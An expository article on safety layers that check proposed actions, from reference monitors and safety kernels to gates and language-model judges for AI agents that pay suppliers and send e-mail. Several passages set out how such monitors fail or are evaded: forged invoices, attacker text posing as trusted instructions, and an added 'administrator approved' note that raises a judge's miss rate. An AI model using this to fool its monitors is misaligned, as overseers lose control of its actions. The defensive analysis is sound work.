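# Deterministic, Fail-Closed and Auditable Safety Layers: What They Guarantee and Where the Guarantees Stop

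## What the three words mean in engineering

A safety layer is a component that checks actions proposed by a signaller, a control program or an AI agent, and can refuse or replace them before they take effect. For example, a railway interlocking keeps a signaller from setting two conflicting routes, and a program can inspect every command from a software agent before the command runs. Builders describe these layers as deterministic, fail-closed and auditable, and present the words as guarantees. All three words have fairly exact engineering meanings, but they guarantee less than they seem to.

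### A gate for bank transfers

Suppose a company lets a software assistant pay its suppliers. The assistant reads invoices and e-mails and proposes transfers. A gate, which is a software safety layer that allows or refuses each proposed action, sits between the assistant and the bank. This gate allows up to €1,000 in transfers per recipient per day, refuses a transfer if anything goes wrong during the check, and records each decision.

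The gate takes as input the proposal (recipient and amount) and some stored state (the date, the cap and the total the recipient has already received that day). The rule adds the new amount to the total and compares the sum with the cap. Only the gate holds the credential that the bank accepts, so a refused transfer cannot be sent another way. The gate then records the time, the proposal, the total, the cap and the verdict.

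A safety layer may not be able to block the actions it forbids. Edictum, an open-source gate for AI agents, once had a Python add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The add-on answered forbidden actions with a decision value that Claude Code rejects, so it blocked nothing, even though its rules and verdicts may have been correct. The makers withdrew it in version 0.19.0.

### Deterministic

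A deterministic layer gives the same output whenever the input and the stored state are the same. The transfer gate can allow €300 to a supplier in the morning, refuse €300 to the same supplier in the afternoon, and still be deterministic, because €800 has already gone out by then and the stored state has changed. An engineer can replay any decision, and needs to test a given case only once unless the code changes.

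Determinism has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Suppose the programmer compares each transfer with the cap but forgets to add the day's earlier transfers. Ten transfers of €900 to one recipient would then go through in one day, and again the next. Engineers call this a systematic fault, a mistake in specification, design or code that recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Repeating a test that missed the fault will not expose it, and an attacker who finds it once can rely on it.

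A sample rule that Edictum publishes shows both kinds of error. It blocks an agent from reading any file whose path contains one of five strings, including ".env", ".pem" and "credentials". Edictum's makers stress that the evaluation uses only pattern matching, with no language model. The rule would therefore always let an agent read a list of passwords saved as notes.txt. This is a miss, in which the layer lets through a forbidden or dangerous action. It would also always block a harmless style guide named credentials-policy.md, and refusing a permitted action like this is called a false block.

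### Fail-closed, and what a refusal protects

A fail-closed layer refuses the action when the check itself hits an error, times out or cannot decide. If the database with the daily totals does not answer, the transfer gate sends no money. A fail-open gate would let the transfer through. Network engineers have long required devices to fail closed. For example, STIG Viewer (2015) reproduces a requirement that routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network deny all further traffic after they fail, because a device that fails open may let outside information in or inside information out.

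People often confuse fail-closed, which means blocking an action when the check itself fails, with default deny, which means refusing every action that no rule expressly permits. A product can have one without the other. Edictum advertises itself as "fail-closed by default", and it does block calls on rule errors, type mismatches and missing fields, but it lets through calls that match no rule unless the user adds a catch-all rule. This difference could be expensive for the company with the payment assistant. If someone gives the assistant a new function for setting up standing orders, and the gate's rules mention only single transfers, a fail-closed gate without default deny will let the standing orders through even when it is working as designed.

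A refusal is safe only if there is a safe state, a condition that the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state. Blocking a transfer from a company's account is usually safe too, but less so if the money was for the month's wages or an insurance premium due at midnight.

Which state counts as safe also depends on what the designer wants to protect. The standard example is a door lock in a fire. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock releases so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays locked to keep thieves out. OSHA (1981), the US workplace-safety agency, ruled on a case of this kind after the Johns-Manville Sales Corporation wrote about the security lock in its research building. The reply, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Security door lock system presently installed in the research and development building*, objects to any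 electronic device that people must press before the panic bar will work, because someone fleeing a smoke-filled room might not find the device and would be trapped at the exit.

One door can avoid this conflict by being fail-secure towards the street and fail-safe towards the corridor. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails, but it permits a panic bar that locks only from the outside. The word "closed" alone does not specify the direction of failure, so the designer has to choose it for each group of people and each asset.

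Aircraft illustrate two more terms, fail-stop and fail-operational. A fail-stop component halts when it fails, rather than continuing with wrong output. A fail-operational system keeps delivering its function after a failure. A severely damaged engine should shut down, because a stopped engine is less dangerous than one that is burning or throwing off parts. But an aeroplane in mid-air has no safe state in which to stop, so its propulsion as a whole has to be fail-operational. Airliners therefore carry at least two engines and can continue with one shut down. Some flight systems keep working after a failure by comparing the outputs of three identical units. If one unit goes wrong, the other two outvote it, and the system switches itself off only after a second failure. A safety layer can refuse every payment for an hour, but one that refused every command to an aircraft's control surfaces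 would cause an accident.

### Auditable

An auditable layer keeps records that let an outsider establish what it decided, on what input and under which rule. An auditor can learn almost nothing about the transfer gate from an entry reading "€300, allowed, 14:02". If the entry also includes the total the gate read, the cap in force at the time and the code version, the auditor can rerun the decision and check whether the verdict is the same. Rerunning it proves little unless the layer is deterministic, because otherwise the same input could produce a different verdict.

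A record can be intact but incomplete. If an employee pays a supplier through the bank's own website, the payment will not appear in the gate's log. Tamper-evident cryptography does not help, because nobody has altered the log. Sometimes information is left out deliberately. Edictum writes a structured event for every evaluation and automatically redacts secret values, which is sensible because a log full of passwords is itself a security risk. But an outsider cannot recompute a decision that depended on a redacted value.

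### Two founding statements in computing

Computer scientists worked out most of these requirements in the first half of the 1970s, after manufacturers began selling multi-user systems in the mid-1960s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do it. The panel was concerned about malicious users who had legitimate access and wrote programs to get at other people's data. Commercial systems at the time had controls against accidents but hardly any against deliberate attacks.

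The panel proposed a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson attached three demands to any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter the mechanism can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
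- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness the engineers can assure. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

The first volume then checks a real system against the list. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. Even if GCOS III is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The system was also open to tampering, as several successful penetration exercises had shown. Anderson also argued that when hired attackers fail to break in, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown.

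In the transfer example, the demands mean that the assistant must not be able to edit the cap or the running total, that no configuration file may hold a second copy of the bank credential, and that the rule should fit on a page or two. The demands don't cover everything the gate depends on, because the panel assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. A thief who logs in as the finance director and raises the cap to €1 million defeats the gate even if it meets every demand, because the system has misidentified the user.

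Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is in today's vocabulary default deny: the mechanism should identify the conditions under which it permits access and refuse in all other cases. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. (The name is unlucky, since the principle protects information and has little to do with fail-safe door locks. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* nevertheless explains it with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out and lets insiders use it only in emergencies.)

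Saltzer and Schroeder support the principle by arguing that a mechanism built on permission tends to fail by refusing, which users detect quickly, while one built on exclusion tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the transfer gate works from a list of approved suppliers and a clerk leaves one out. The gate refuses the payment, the supplier telephones, and someone corrects the list. If the gate works instead from a list of known fraudsters and the clerk leaves one out, the payment goes through and nobody complains. These are only tendencies, and the argument assumes that someone affected by a wrong refusal is around to protest.

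Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder include access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to bypass a check. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The transfer gate could fail this way if a supplier has already received €600 today and two proposals of €300 arrive together. If the gate reads the total once and uses it for both, each sum comes to €900, so both transfers pass and the supplier ends the day with €1,200.

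The same paper complicates the case for fail-closed designs, because it counts unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside theft and alteration of information. If a gate refuses everything when its database stops responding, anyone who can overload the database can stop the company's payments. The paper also treats records as a weak substitute for prevention. A burglar who forces open a flimsy filing cabinet leaves visible damage, but a clever intruder in a computer can undo the damage and erase the stored traces. The paper presents all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and cautions that a narrow focus on mechanisms, especially logically unbeatable ones, may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole".

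### Where a learned component can sit

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. It can propose actions to a safety layer, supply the facts the layer uses to decide, or make the layer's decisions itself.

Using a language model as the proposer leaves the classical scheme almost unchanged, because Anderson's panel already assumed that the controlled program might be hostile. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) apply the scheme to language models in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The model proposes an action from a finite list of types, a deterministic checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter carries out allowed actions. An append-only log keeps the record. If the checker is correct and nothing bypasses it, no model output, however manipulated,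 can cause a denied action. Bhattarai and Vu limit this claim to what they call authorization security. A user with permission to send e-mail can still send a harmful message, and an assistant deceived by a forged invoice can still pay a fraudster €1,000 a day.

A model in the sensor position is harder to notice. Suppose the company raises the cap for suppliers under contract, and the gate identifies those suppliers from the output of a model that reads scanned contracts. The rule is still deterministic and an auditor can still replay it, but it now depends on a model's reading of a document that a stranger may have written. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the privileged part receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields instead of raw documents, but they concede that the processing that produces those fields can be attacked. They also describe a filter that checks only text messages,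 so its rule is never applied to a dangerous request in an attached image.

A model used as a judge inside the layer decides whether a payment looks legitimate. Its appeal is that it can catch things no one wrote a rule for. Bhattarai and Vu object that a judge that reads the attacker's text in the same stream as its own instructions has no unforgeable way to tell the two apart, so it can make successful attacks less frequent but can't rule them out. They sketch a proof that some successful attack exists, but don't estimate how often one would work.

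A learned model can also be deterministic. If its weights are frozen, it runs without random sampling, and the hardware computes identically each time, it returns the same verdict for the same input. But it does not meet Anderson's third requirement, because it has billions of learned parameters instead of a page of rules, and nobody can examine it completely enough to know which payments it will let through.

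## Proofs about gates that can only refuse

Anderson's panel wanted a checking mechanism small enough for engineers to prove correct. If the mechanism can only allow or refuse actions, a proof can establish that forbidden actions never happen, but not that required actions do, because the mechanism can't make the controlled program act.

### Safety kernels

Security engineers in the 1980s often built systems around a security kernel, a small and fairly simple component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission (doing something the system should not do), but not of faults of omission (failing to do something it should). For example, a kernel in an infusion pump could stop the software from exceeding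 a maximum dose, but it couldn't make crashed software deliver the next dose.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates Rushby's argument as two conditions. The kernel must control every variable that the safety requirement mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the requirement false. Rushby writes the latter condition as

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

where P is the requirement and op\* is the set of all sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel. P must hold after every one of them. Since the formula assumes nothing about the software outside the kernel, that software can be enormous, badly written or malicious.

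Ammann applies the idea to a road junction. His kernel stores the colour of each light and the time it last changed, and the rest of the software can change a light only by calling one of the kernel's operations. The kernel must enforce four requirements. In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions must show red. A red light can change only after the conflicting directions have been red for a clearance period, and a yellow light must stay yellow for a set time. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period. For each requirement, Ammann then checks the operations that could break it. For the clearance period, those are the only two operations that can change a red light.

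This kernel prevents a faulty program from switching a light straight from green to red, a mistake that other researchers had found in a published example program. But a kernel that refused every change would also satisfy all four requirements, even though it would leave one road's light red forever.

The condition about control matters in practice because a short circuit can light two conflicting greens even when every command was correct, and no kernel inside the controller can prevent that. Real junctions therefore have a separate hardware monitor that checks the signals. However, the monitor applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds everywhere. If a traffic engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of clearance, the kernel will refuse any total under six seconds, but the monitor will accept five. Ammann recommends having both the kernel and the monitor.

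His proof is about a specification in Z, a mathematical notation, which he then translates informally into the programming language Ada. The printed Ada excerpt swaps the lists of permitted values for two variables. A compiler would reject that error, but it would accept a delay of 0.4 seconds where the specification requires 4.

*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) developed the idea for systems whose other software is unreliable or of unknown quality. Wika and Knight had been working on an experimental neurosurgical device. They defined general classes of policy with adjustable parameters, and a translator generated the kernel from those parameters, so that engineers didn't have to write each kernel from scratch. A year later, Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* reported on two case studies, the surgical device and the University of Virginia's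 reactor. Wika concluded that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant set of policies, those directly related to operating the device, despite certain component failures. The case studies are evidence that engineers can build such kernels, but they don't measure how many accidents the kernels would prevent.

### What halting a program can enforce

Rushby tied his argument to the functions a kernel provides. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) generalised it to any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program before it breaks a policy. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most other enforcement mechanisms in operating systems. Such a mechanism has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

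Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, meaning a requirement whose violations each occur at some finite point in the sequence of events. "No recipient gets more than €1,000 in a day" is a safety property, because one particular transfer breaks the cap and nothing later can undo that. A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "Every invoice is eventually paid", is called a liveness property. The invoice requirement is not a safety property, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid tomorrow, however long it has been waiting.

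The proof starts from the fact that a monitor watches one run of the program at a time, so it must judge each run separately, which rules out some policies. Suppose the payment assistant pays a certain supplier on Tuesdays while the company is in secret takeover talks, and on Wednesdays otherwise. Anyone who knows this can learn about the talks from the date of a payment. But no single run breaks a rule, because the leak comes from the difference between runs. Schneider concludes that no monitor can exactly enforce a policy that information does not flow from one place to another.

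The monitor also has to stop a partial run that is unacceptable as it stands, even if some continuation would make it acceptable, because the program might end at any moment. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never reject that run. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except provide the service. But the program can satisfy this rule by shutting down after payment, without providing the service. No monitor of this kind can enforce the stronger rule that payment guarantees service.

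The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, the rule that no user may wait more than 30 seconds for a resource is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the user is still left waiting.

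Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into a general condition. They distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. To be enforceable, a policy must be one that only preventable actions can break. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by observing the failure, counting ticks and blocking logins in the meantime.
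- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because the thing that finally breaks the rule is a tick.

Both rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense. Basin and colleagues prove that their condition, together with some computability requirements, is sufficient as well as necessary.

Their distinction matters for the transfer gate. Suppose the company wants to cap each supplier's total payments at €1,000 a day, including payments employees make through the bank's website. If the assistant has sent a supplier €600 and an employee then sends another €600, the second payment breaks the cap. The gate may detect that payment in the bank's records, but it can't stop it. It can enforce a narrower rule, that the assistant never makes a transfer that takes the supplier's known total for the day over €1,000.

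### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can halt a program, suppress its actions and insert actions on its behalf, which they call edit automata. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. A monitor that blocks everything is usually sound but not transparent.

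An edit automaton can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must have a later confirmation. When the program tries to pay, the monitor withholds the payment and lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. If the program later confirms, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together. If it never confirms, the monitor never releases the payment, so there is nothing to confirm and the policy holds without the monitor forcing a confirmation.

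The same trick works for a class that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinitely long run obeys such a policy exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which everything so far is acceptable, and the monitor can release what it has held back at each of those points. The class includes every safety property and some, but not all, liveness properties. For example, it excludes the policy that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program can obey that policy while always opening a new file before closing the previous one. At least one file is then always open, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it can release what it is holding.

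The method also requires that the monitor be able to pretend an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't do this with an e-mail if the program needs the recipient's reply before it continues, because the message has to be delivered and the monitor can't take it back afterward. Some other actions have a different effect if they are delayed, and a monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

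### Gates for agents that pay and send e-mail

Many actions of AI agents are irreversible in this way. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what a gate can do when it must decide before each action takes effect. The main example is an assistant that sends e-mails and transfers money. The gate can allow an action, block it or substitute another one.

Ray adapts soundness and transparency to this setting. A gate is sound if, whatever the assistant proposes, the actions it lets through never break the rule. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of proposals that obeys the rule throughout. Theorem 1 assumes a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that the gate can look up without error, and a rule that at least one sequence of actions obeys. Under these assumptions, a deterministic gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is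 a safety property and the gate's form of memory, a finite set of states with some stored values and counters, is enough to recognise every sequence that has not yet broken the rule.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that keeps track of the actions that have taken effect and refuses any action that would break the rule. Refusing an action can't break a safety property because a blocked action has no effect.

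The other direction is closer to Schneider's argument. If the rule isn't a safety property, there is a forbidden infinite sequence whose every finite beginning also begins a permitted sequence. Suppose the assistant proposes the forbidden sequence one action at a time. At each step the gate has the same information it would have in a permitted sequence, so transparency requires it to allow the action. It therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence. Ray shows that substituting actions or deciding at random does not avoid this problem.

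The last step of the written proof has a gap. Ray defines an unsound gate as one that lets through a sequence whose beginning no continuation could repair, but the forbidden sequence in the argument has no such beginning. By that definition, a gate that allowed everything would be sound for the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because a confirmation could always still arrive. The argument works if soundness instead requires the whole sequence to obey the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues.

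With that correction, Ray's example shows why the gate can't enforce the confirmation rule. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. If the gate refuses, it may have blocked a payment that the assistant was going to confirm, so it isn't transparent. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. An edit automaton could hold the payment until it is confirmed, but only if the payment can wait and the assistant can continue without it.

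The company can instead change the rule to require confirmation before payment. This is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by storing one bit for each pending payment. Requiring confirmation within 24 hours after payment would not help. That rule is also a safety property, but it is broken when the deadline passes, which the gate cannot prevent, so it fails Basin and colleagues' test.

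### Two exact rules and one that needs a judge

Ray gives the assistant three rules. One is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate can check this as the transfer gate does, using a trusted clock for the date.

Under another rule, the assistant may not send anything after the user revokes its access. The gate needs one bit of memory to check this. It can enforce the rule because it controls sending, even though it doesn't control when the user revokes access. Both checks are exact if the date, the amounts and the notice of revocation are correct.

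The remaining rule forbids the assistant from e-mailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The gate can easily check the list, but personal data is harder to check for because it depends on what the text means. For example, "The tall consultant who left the cardiology ward in March" may identify someone without containing a name or a number. The company could have the gate search for telephone and passport numbers, but that deterministic check would enforce a different rule. Theorem 1 would cover the original rule if the gate could look up, without error, whether a message contains personal data. Nobody has such a lookup, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model that scores each message.

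The gate blocks messages that score above some threshold. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 permitted e-mails and 100 forbidden ones. With a high threshold, the gate might block 50 of the permitted e-mails and miss 20 of the forbidden ones. With a lower threshold, it might miss only 5 forbidden e-mails but block 200 permitted ones. The company can choose the threshold, but changing it always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

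Ray also applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which gives the lowest false-block rate achievable for any given miss rate. No rule that uses the same information can do better, however it combines or wraps the scores. Better information can help. For example, telling a judge that the recipient is the patient's own doctor may let it separate cases that look identical from the text alone. Ray asks developers to report the miss rate and false-block rate at the threshold they intend to use, because the usual summary statistic averages performance over all thresholds, and a judge can do well on that average but poorly at the chosen threshold.

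### How small error rates add up

A false-block rate of 5% per step can interrupt most tasks that take many steps. If a task takes 20 steps, all of them permitted, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that every step gets through is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the gate interrupts about 64% of such tasks. To interrupt no more than 10% of them, the judge would need a false-block rate of about 0.5% per step.

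The judge's errors are often correlated. If it flags the company's standard e-mail footer, it will block every message in some tasks and none in others. In the extreme case, where the judge is wrong about either every step of a task or none, a 5% error rate interrupts only 5% of tasks, but those tasks make no progress. A developer therefore needs to count interrupted tasks as well as interrupted steps.

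Misses add up in the same way. Ray gives the chance of at least one miss as 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ, where β is the miss rate and H is the number of independent forbidden proposals. If β is 5%, an attacker who gets 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If only one proposal in ten is forbidden, the chance over 20 steps is about 10%.

A fallible judge can have a mathematical guarantee, but a weaker one than the cap has. Ray uses conformal risk control, a method that sets the threshold from a sample of known violations. The method guarantees that the chance of a miss stays below a chosen limit on average, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the violations in use resemble those in the sample. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step task below 5%, the basic version has to hold each step to 0.25%. That takes at least 399 sample violations, even if the judge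 catches every one. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by blocking everything, which makes the assistant useless.

An attacker can also make violations look different from those in the sample. In Ray's model, the attacker changes only the text that the judge reads, not the action, for instance by adding a note that an administrator has approved the message. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most two percentage points per step, the 5% guarantee for a 20-step task weakens to 45%. The company could not restore 5% by calibrating to a stricter target, because the two points alone exceed the 0.25% allowed per step. Even with a smaller increase, this correction would require a proven limit on how much the changes can raise the miss rate.

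### Why logs of ungated runs can mislead

A company might try to predict how a gate will perform by running the assistant without one, recording its actions, and having the judge score the record. This works only if blocking an action would not change what happens next, but with an agent, blocking usually does change it. An assistant whose transfer is blocked may give up, ask the user, try a smaller amount, or e-mail the supplier for different bank details.

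Ray proves the point with two imaginary systems. Each proposes two actions, and the judge provides no information because it gives every action the same score. In both systems, the first action is sometimes forbidden, and if it is carried out, the second is always harmless. Logs from runs without a gate therefore can't be used to tell the systems apart. They differ only after the gate blocks the first action, when one system proposes a harmless second action and the other sometimes proposes another forbidden one.

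Suppose the company will accept no violations. Since the judge provides no information, the gate has to block the first action in both systems. In the first system it can then allow the second action, but in the other it must block both. If forbidden actions make up 10% of the proposals wherever they can occur, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 permitted actions per run in the first system and 1.8 in the other. No analysis of the ungated logs could have revealed this difference, because those logs contain no blocks.

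This happened in Ray's own experiments, where some attacks succeeded with a gate in place and failed without one. Theorem 1 remains true in these cases because soundness covers every possible stream of proposals, including those the assistant makes after a refusal. The logs can't be used to measure the gate's drawbacks, or the miss rate of a gate that depends on a judge.

### Whether deterministic boundaries are necessary, and whether they are enough

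Bhattarai and Vu make a stronger claim than any of these theorems. They argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model will keep instructions separate from data, so secure authorisation requires deterministic enforcement outside the model. They also argue that their architecture is sufficient for secure authorisation.

The impossibility claim, their Theorem 3.3, concerns systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single stream, with no reliable outside label to show where each part came from. The claim is that some text written by an attacker will then have a non-zero probability of passing as a trusted instruction. The proof sketch is that any learned classifier has to judge by content, and an attacker can write any content, so the attacker can write something that crosses the classifier's boundary.

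The sketch leaves out some cases. A classifier that treats everything as data can't be fooled but is useless, so the theorem must at least assume that the system accepts some instructions. A harder case is a system where the company's instructions always occupy the first 500 words and outsiders can write only after that point. A model that obeyed only those 500 words would be safe from forgery. Bhattarai and Vu reply that models treat position as a statistical signal that persuasive text can override. This is plausible for current models, but it is an empirical claim. The sketch doesn't prove that training could never produce a model that follows the rule exactly, and a non-zero probability of failure could be as small as one in a trillion.

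Nobody has a proof that a trained model keeps instructions and data apart, so a company that wants a guarantee today has to get it from something outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu aim to prevent every forbidden action, whatever the attacker writes, so a low failure rate is not enough for them. But a company that stands to lose at most €50 might reasonably prefer a low failure rate to a guarantee.

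The sufficiency claim, Theorem 4.1, is the familiar guarantee about a correct checker that nothing bypasses. It holds but adds little, because it follows almost directly from its assumptions. The difficult part is showing that a real system meets those assumptions.

The architecture also controls the flow of information. Each document carries a label such as "internal" or "confidential", and a deterministic check compares the labels of the source and the destination before any transfer. Bhattarai and Vu want this check partly because agents with shared memory can leak information. In their example, an agent learns a researcher's preferred methods for crystallography experiments, stores them in a common file, and later reveals the unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. By Schneider's result, no monitor can enforce a rule that forbids exactly such leaks. The labels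 enforce a stricter rule, so they may also stop the agent from sending harmless information that came from a confidential file.

Bhattarai and Vu call their boundaries one essential layer and not a complete solution, which is consistent with the view that no single layer is enough. Their theorems also support that view, because a gate that enforces the cap exactly still can't distinguish a forged invoice from a real one.

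Adding layers doesn't necessarily make a system safe. Schneider notes that several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together, which helps when each policy is exact. With fallible judges, the result depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 5% of permitted actions, and a gate blocks any action that either judge rejects. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 1% of violations and blocks 9.75% of permitted actions. But under Ray's bounds, which don't assume independence, the gate can miss up to 10% of violations. It misses that many if both judges miss the same violations, which is likely when both are language models reading the same forged invoice.

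Adding an exact cap to a judge is more useful than adding another judge of the same kind. The judge makes fraudulent payments less frequent, and the cap limits the loss to €1,000 per recipient per day even when the judge fails completely. But layers that can only refuse payments can't ensure that an honest supplier gets paid, however many there are.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A gate can perfectly enforce a wrong rule. Sometimes the formal rule covers less than its author intended. Schneider discusses a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The policy works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of getting a message out, and some of these may be deep in the system. In other cases the rule covers too much. Ammann's first draft required a green light to stay green for a minimum time. He removed this requirement from the kernel because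 an ambulance may need the light to change sooner, and ending a green early is not in itself dangerous.

One reply is to prove theorems about the rule as well as the gate. Schneider points out that existing verification tools can analyse his policies because they are expressed as automata, so an engineer can derive a rule's consequences and compare them with what its author wanted. For example, the transfer cap allows one recipient to receive €31,000 in a 31-day month, which may surprise the finance director. An attempt to prove that no supplier receives more than €1,000 a day would fail if the gate identifies recipients by account number, because a supplier with two accounts can receive €2,000.

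Ammann found a flaw in this way. His proofs worked only after he added the condition that no direction may conflict with itself. Without that condition, an error in the table of conflicting directions could have required a light to stay red permanently.

Software can do some of this analysis automatically, but Ray shows that there are limits. If the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero, no algorithm can determine, for every set of rules, even whether it ever refuses anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so the algorithm would also have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

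An algorithm can answer the question if the rules are more restricted. Totals may only increase, the rules may compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's total must be separate from the others. The algorithm can then treat all totals above the cap as equivalent, and it needs to examine only one recipient because recipients do not affect each other. Daily caps and revocation both fit these restrictions. If the company lets refunds reduce the daily total, its rule no longer fits. Such a rule may still be easy to analyse, but Ray's result no longer guarantees an answer.

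Even a successful proof only compares one formal statement with another, and a person has to write both. Ammann calls deriving the right safety requirements crucial but leaves it outside the scope of his paper. If the finance director meant €100 but typed €1,000 into both the rule and the theorem, the proof will still succeed.

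## Proofs for machines that cannot simply stop

A refused payment leaves the money where it was, so the gates in the previous section could enforce a cap simply by refusing payments. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 20 metres in the next second even if its safety layer refuses every command. If the layer blocks a command, the car either keeps following the previous one or coasts, and both can end in a collision. Cars, aircraft and robots therefore need run-time assurance, a safety layer that hands control to a trusted backup before an accident becomes unavoidable.

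Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a moving machine by the equation

ẋ = F(x, u)

where x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), u is the command to the engine and brakes, and F gives the resulting rate of change. The equation needs a value of u at every moment. In their example of a car heading for a wall, u = 0 means continuing at constant speed, so a layer that replaces a bad command with no command still lets the car hit the wall.

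A rule against collisions also fails Basin and colleagues' test for enforceable rules, because the passage of time alone can break it. Run-time assurance avoids this limit because it can insert actions such as braking, as Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can.

### The Simplex architecture

Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, credit to Sha and colleagues. It has four parts:

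- The primary controller drives the machine in normal operation. It can be a pilot, a neural network or complicated software, and nobody has to verify it.
- The monitor reads the machine's state and the proposed command, and works out whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after that command.
- The switch passes the command on if the answer is yes, and otherwise gives control to the backup.
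- The backup controller does something simple enough for engineers to verify, such as braking as hard as possible.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it did so the moment the danger had passed, the primary controller might repeat its mistake at once, and the car would lurch between braking and accelerating. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, suggest keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. They also warn that stability doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot can follow its path stably and still swing far enough to one side to hit something.

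### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety requirement as a quantity φ that must not become negative. For the car, φ is the distance to the wall. The constraint set contains every state that meets all the requirements now:

C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit the wall yet. The safe set, C_S, is a part of C_A that excludes such states. It must satisfy a condition called forward invariance when the backup is in control:

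x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

If the machine is in the safe set when the backup takes over, it stays there from then on. Every state in that set meets the requirements, so the machine never violates them.

The safety proof for Simplex is short. Suppose the machine starts in the safe set. At each step, the monitor computes the state that the proposed command would lead to, and the switch allows the command only if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, the backup acts from the current state, which is in the safe set, and forward invariance keeps the next state there too. The machine therefore ends every step in the safe set. Like Rushby's argument about kernels, this proof does not depend on how the untrusted part chooses its commands, so developers can retrain a neural network without redoing the proof.

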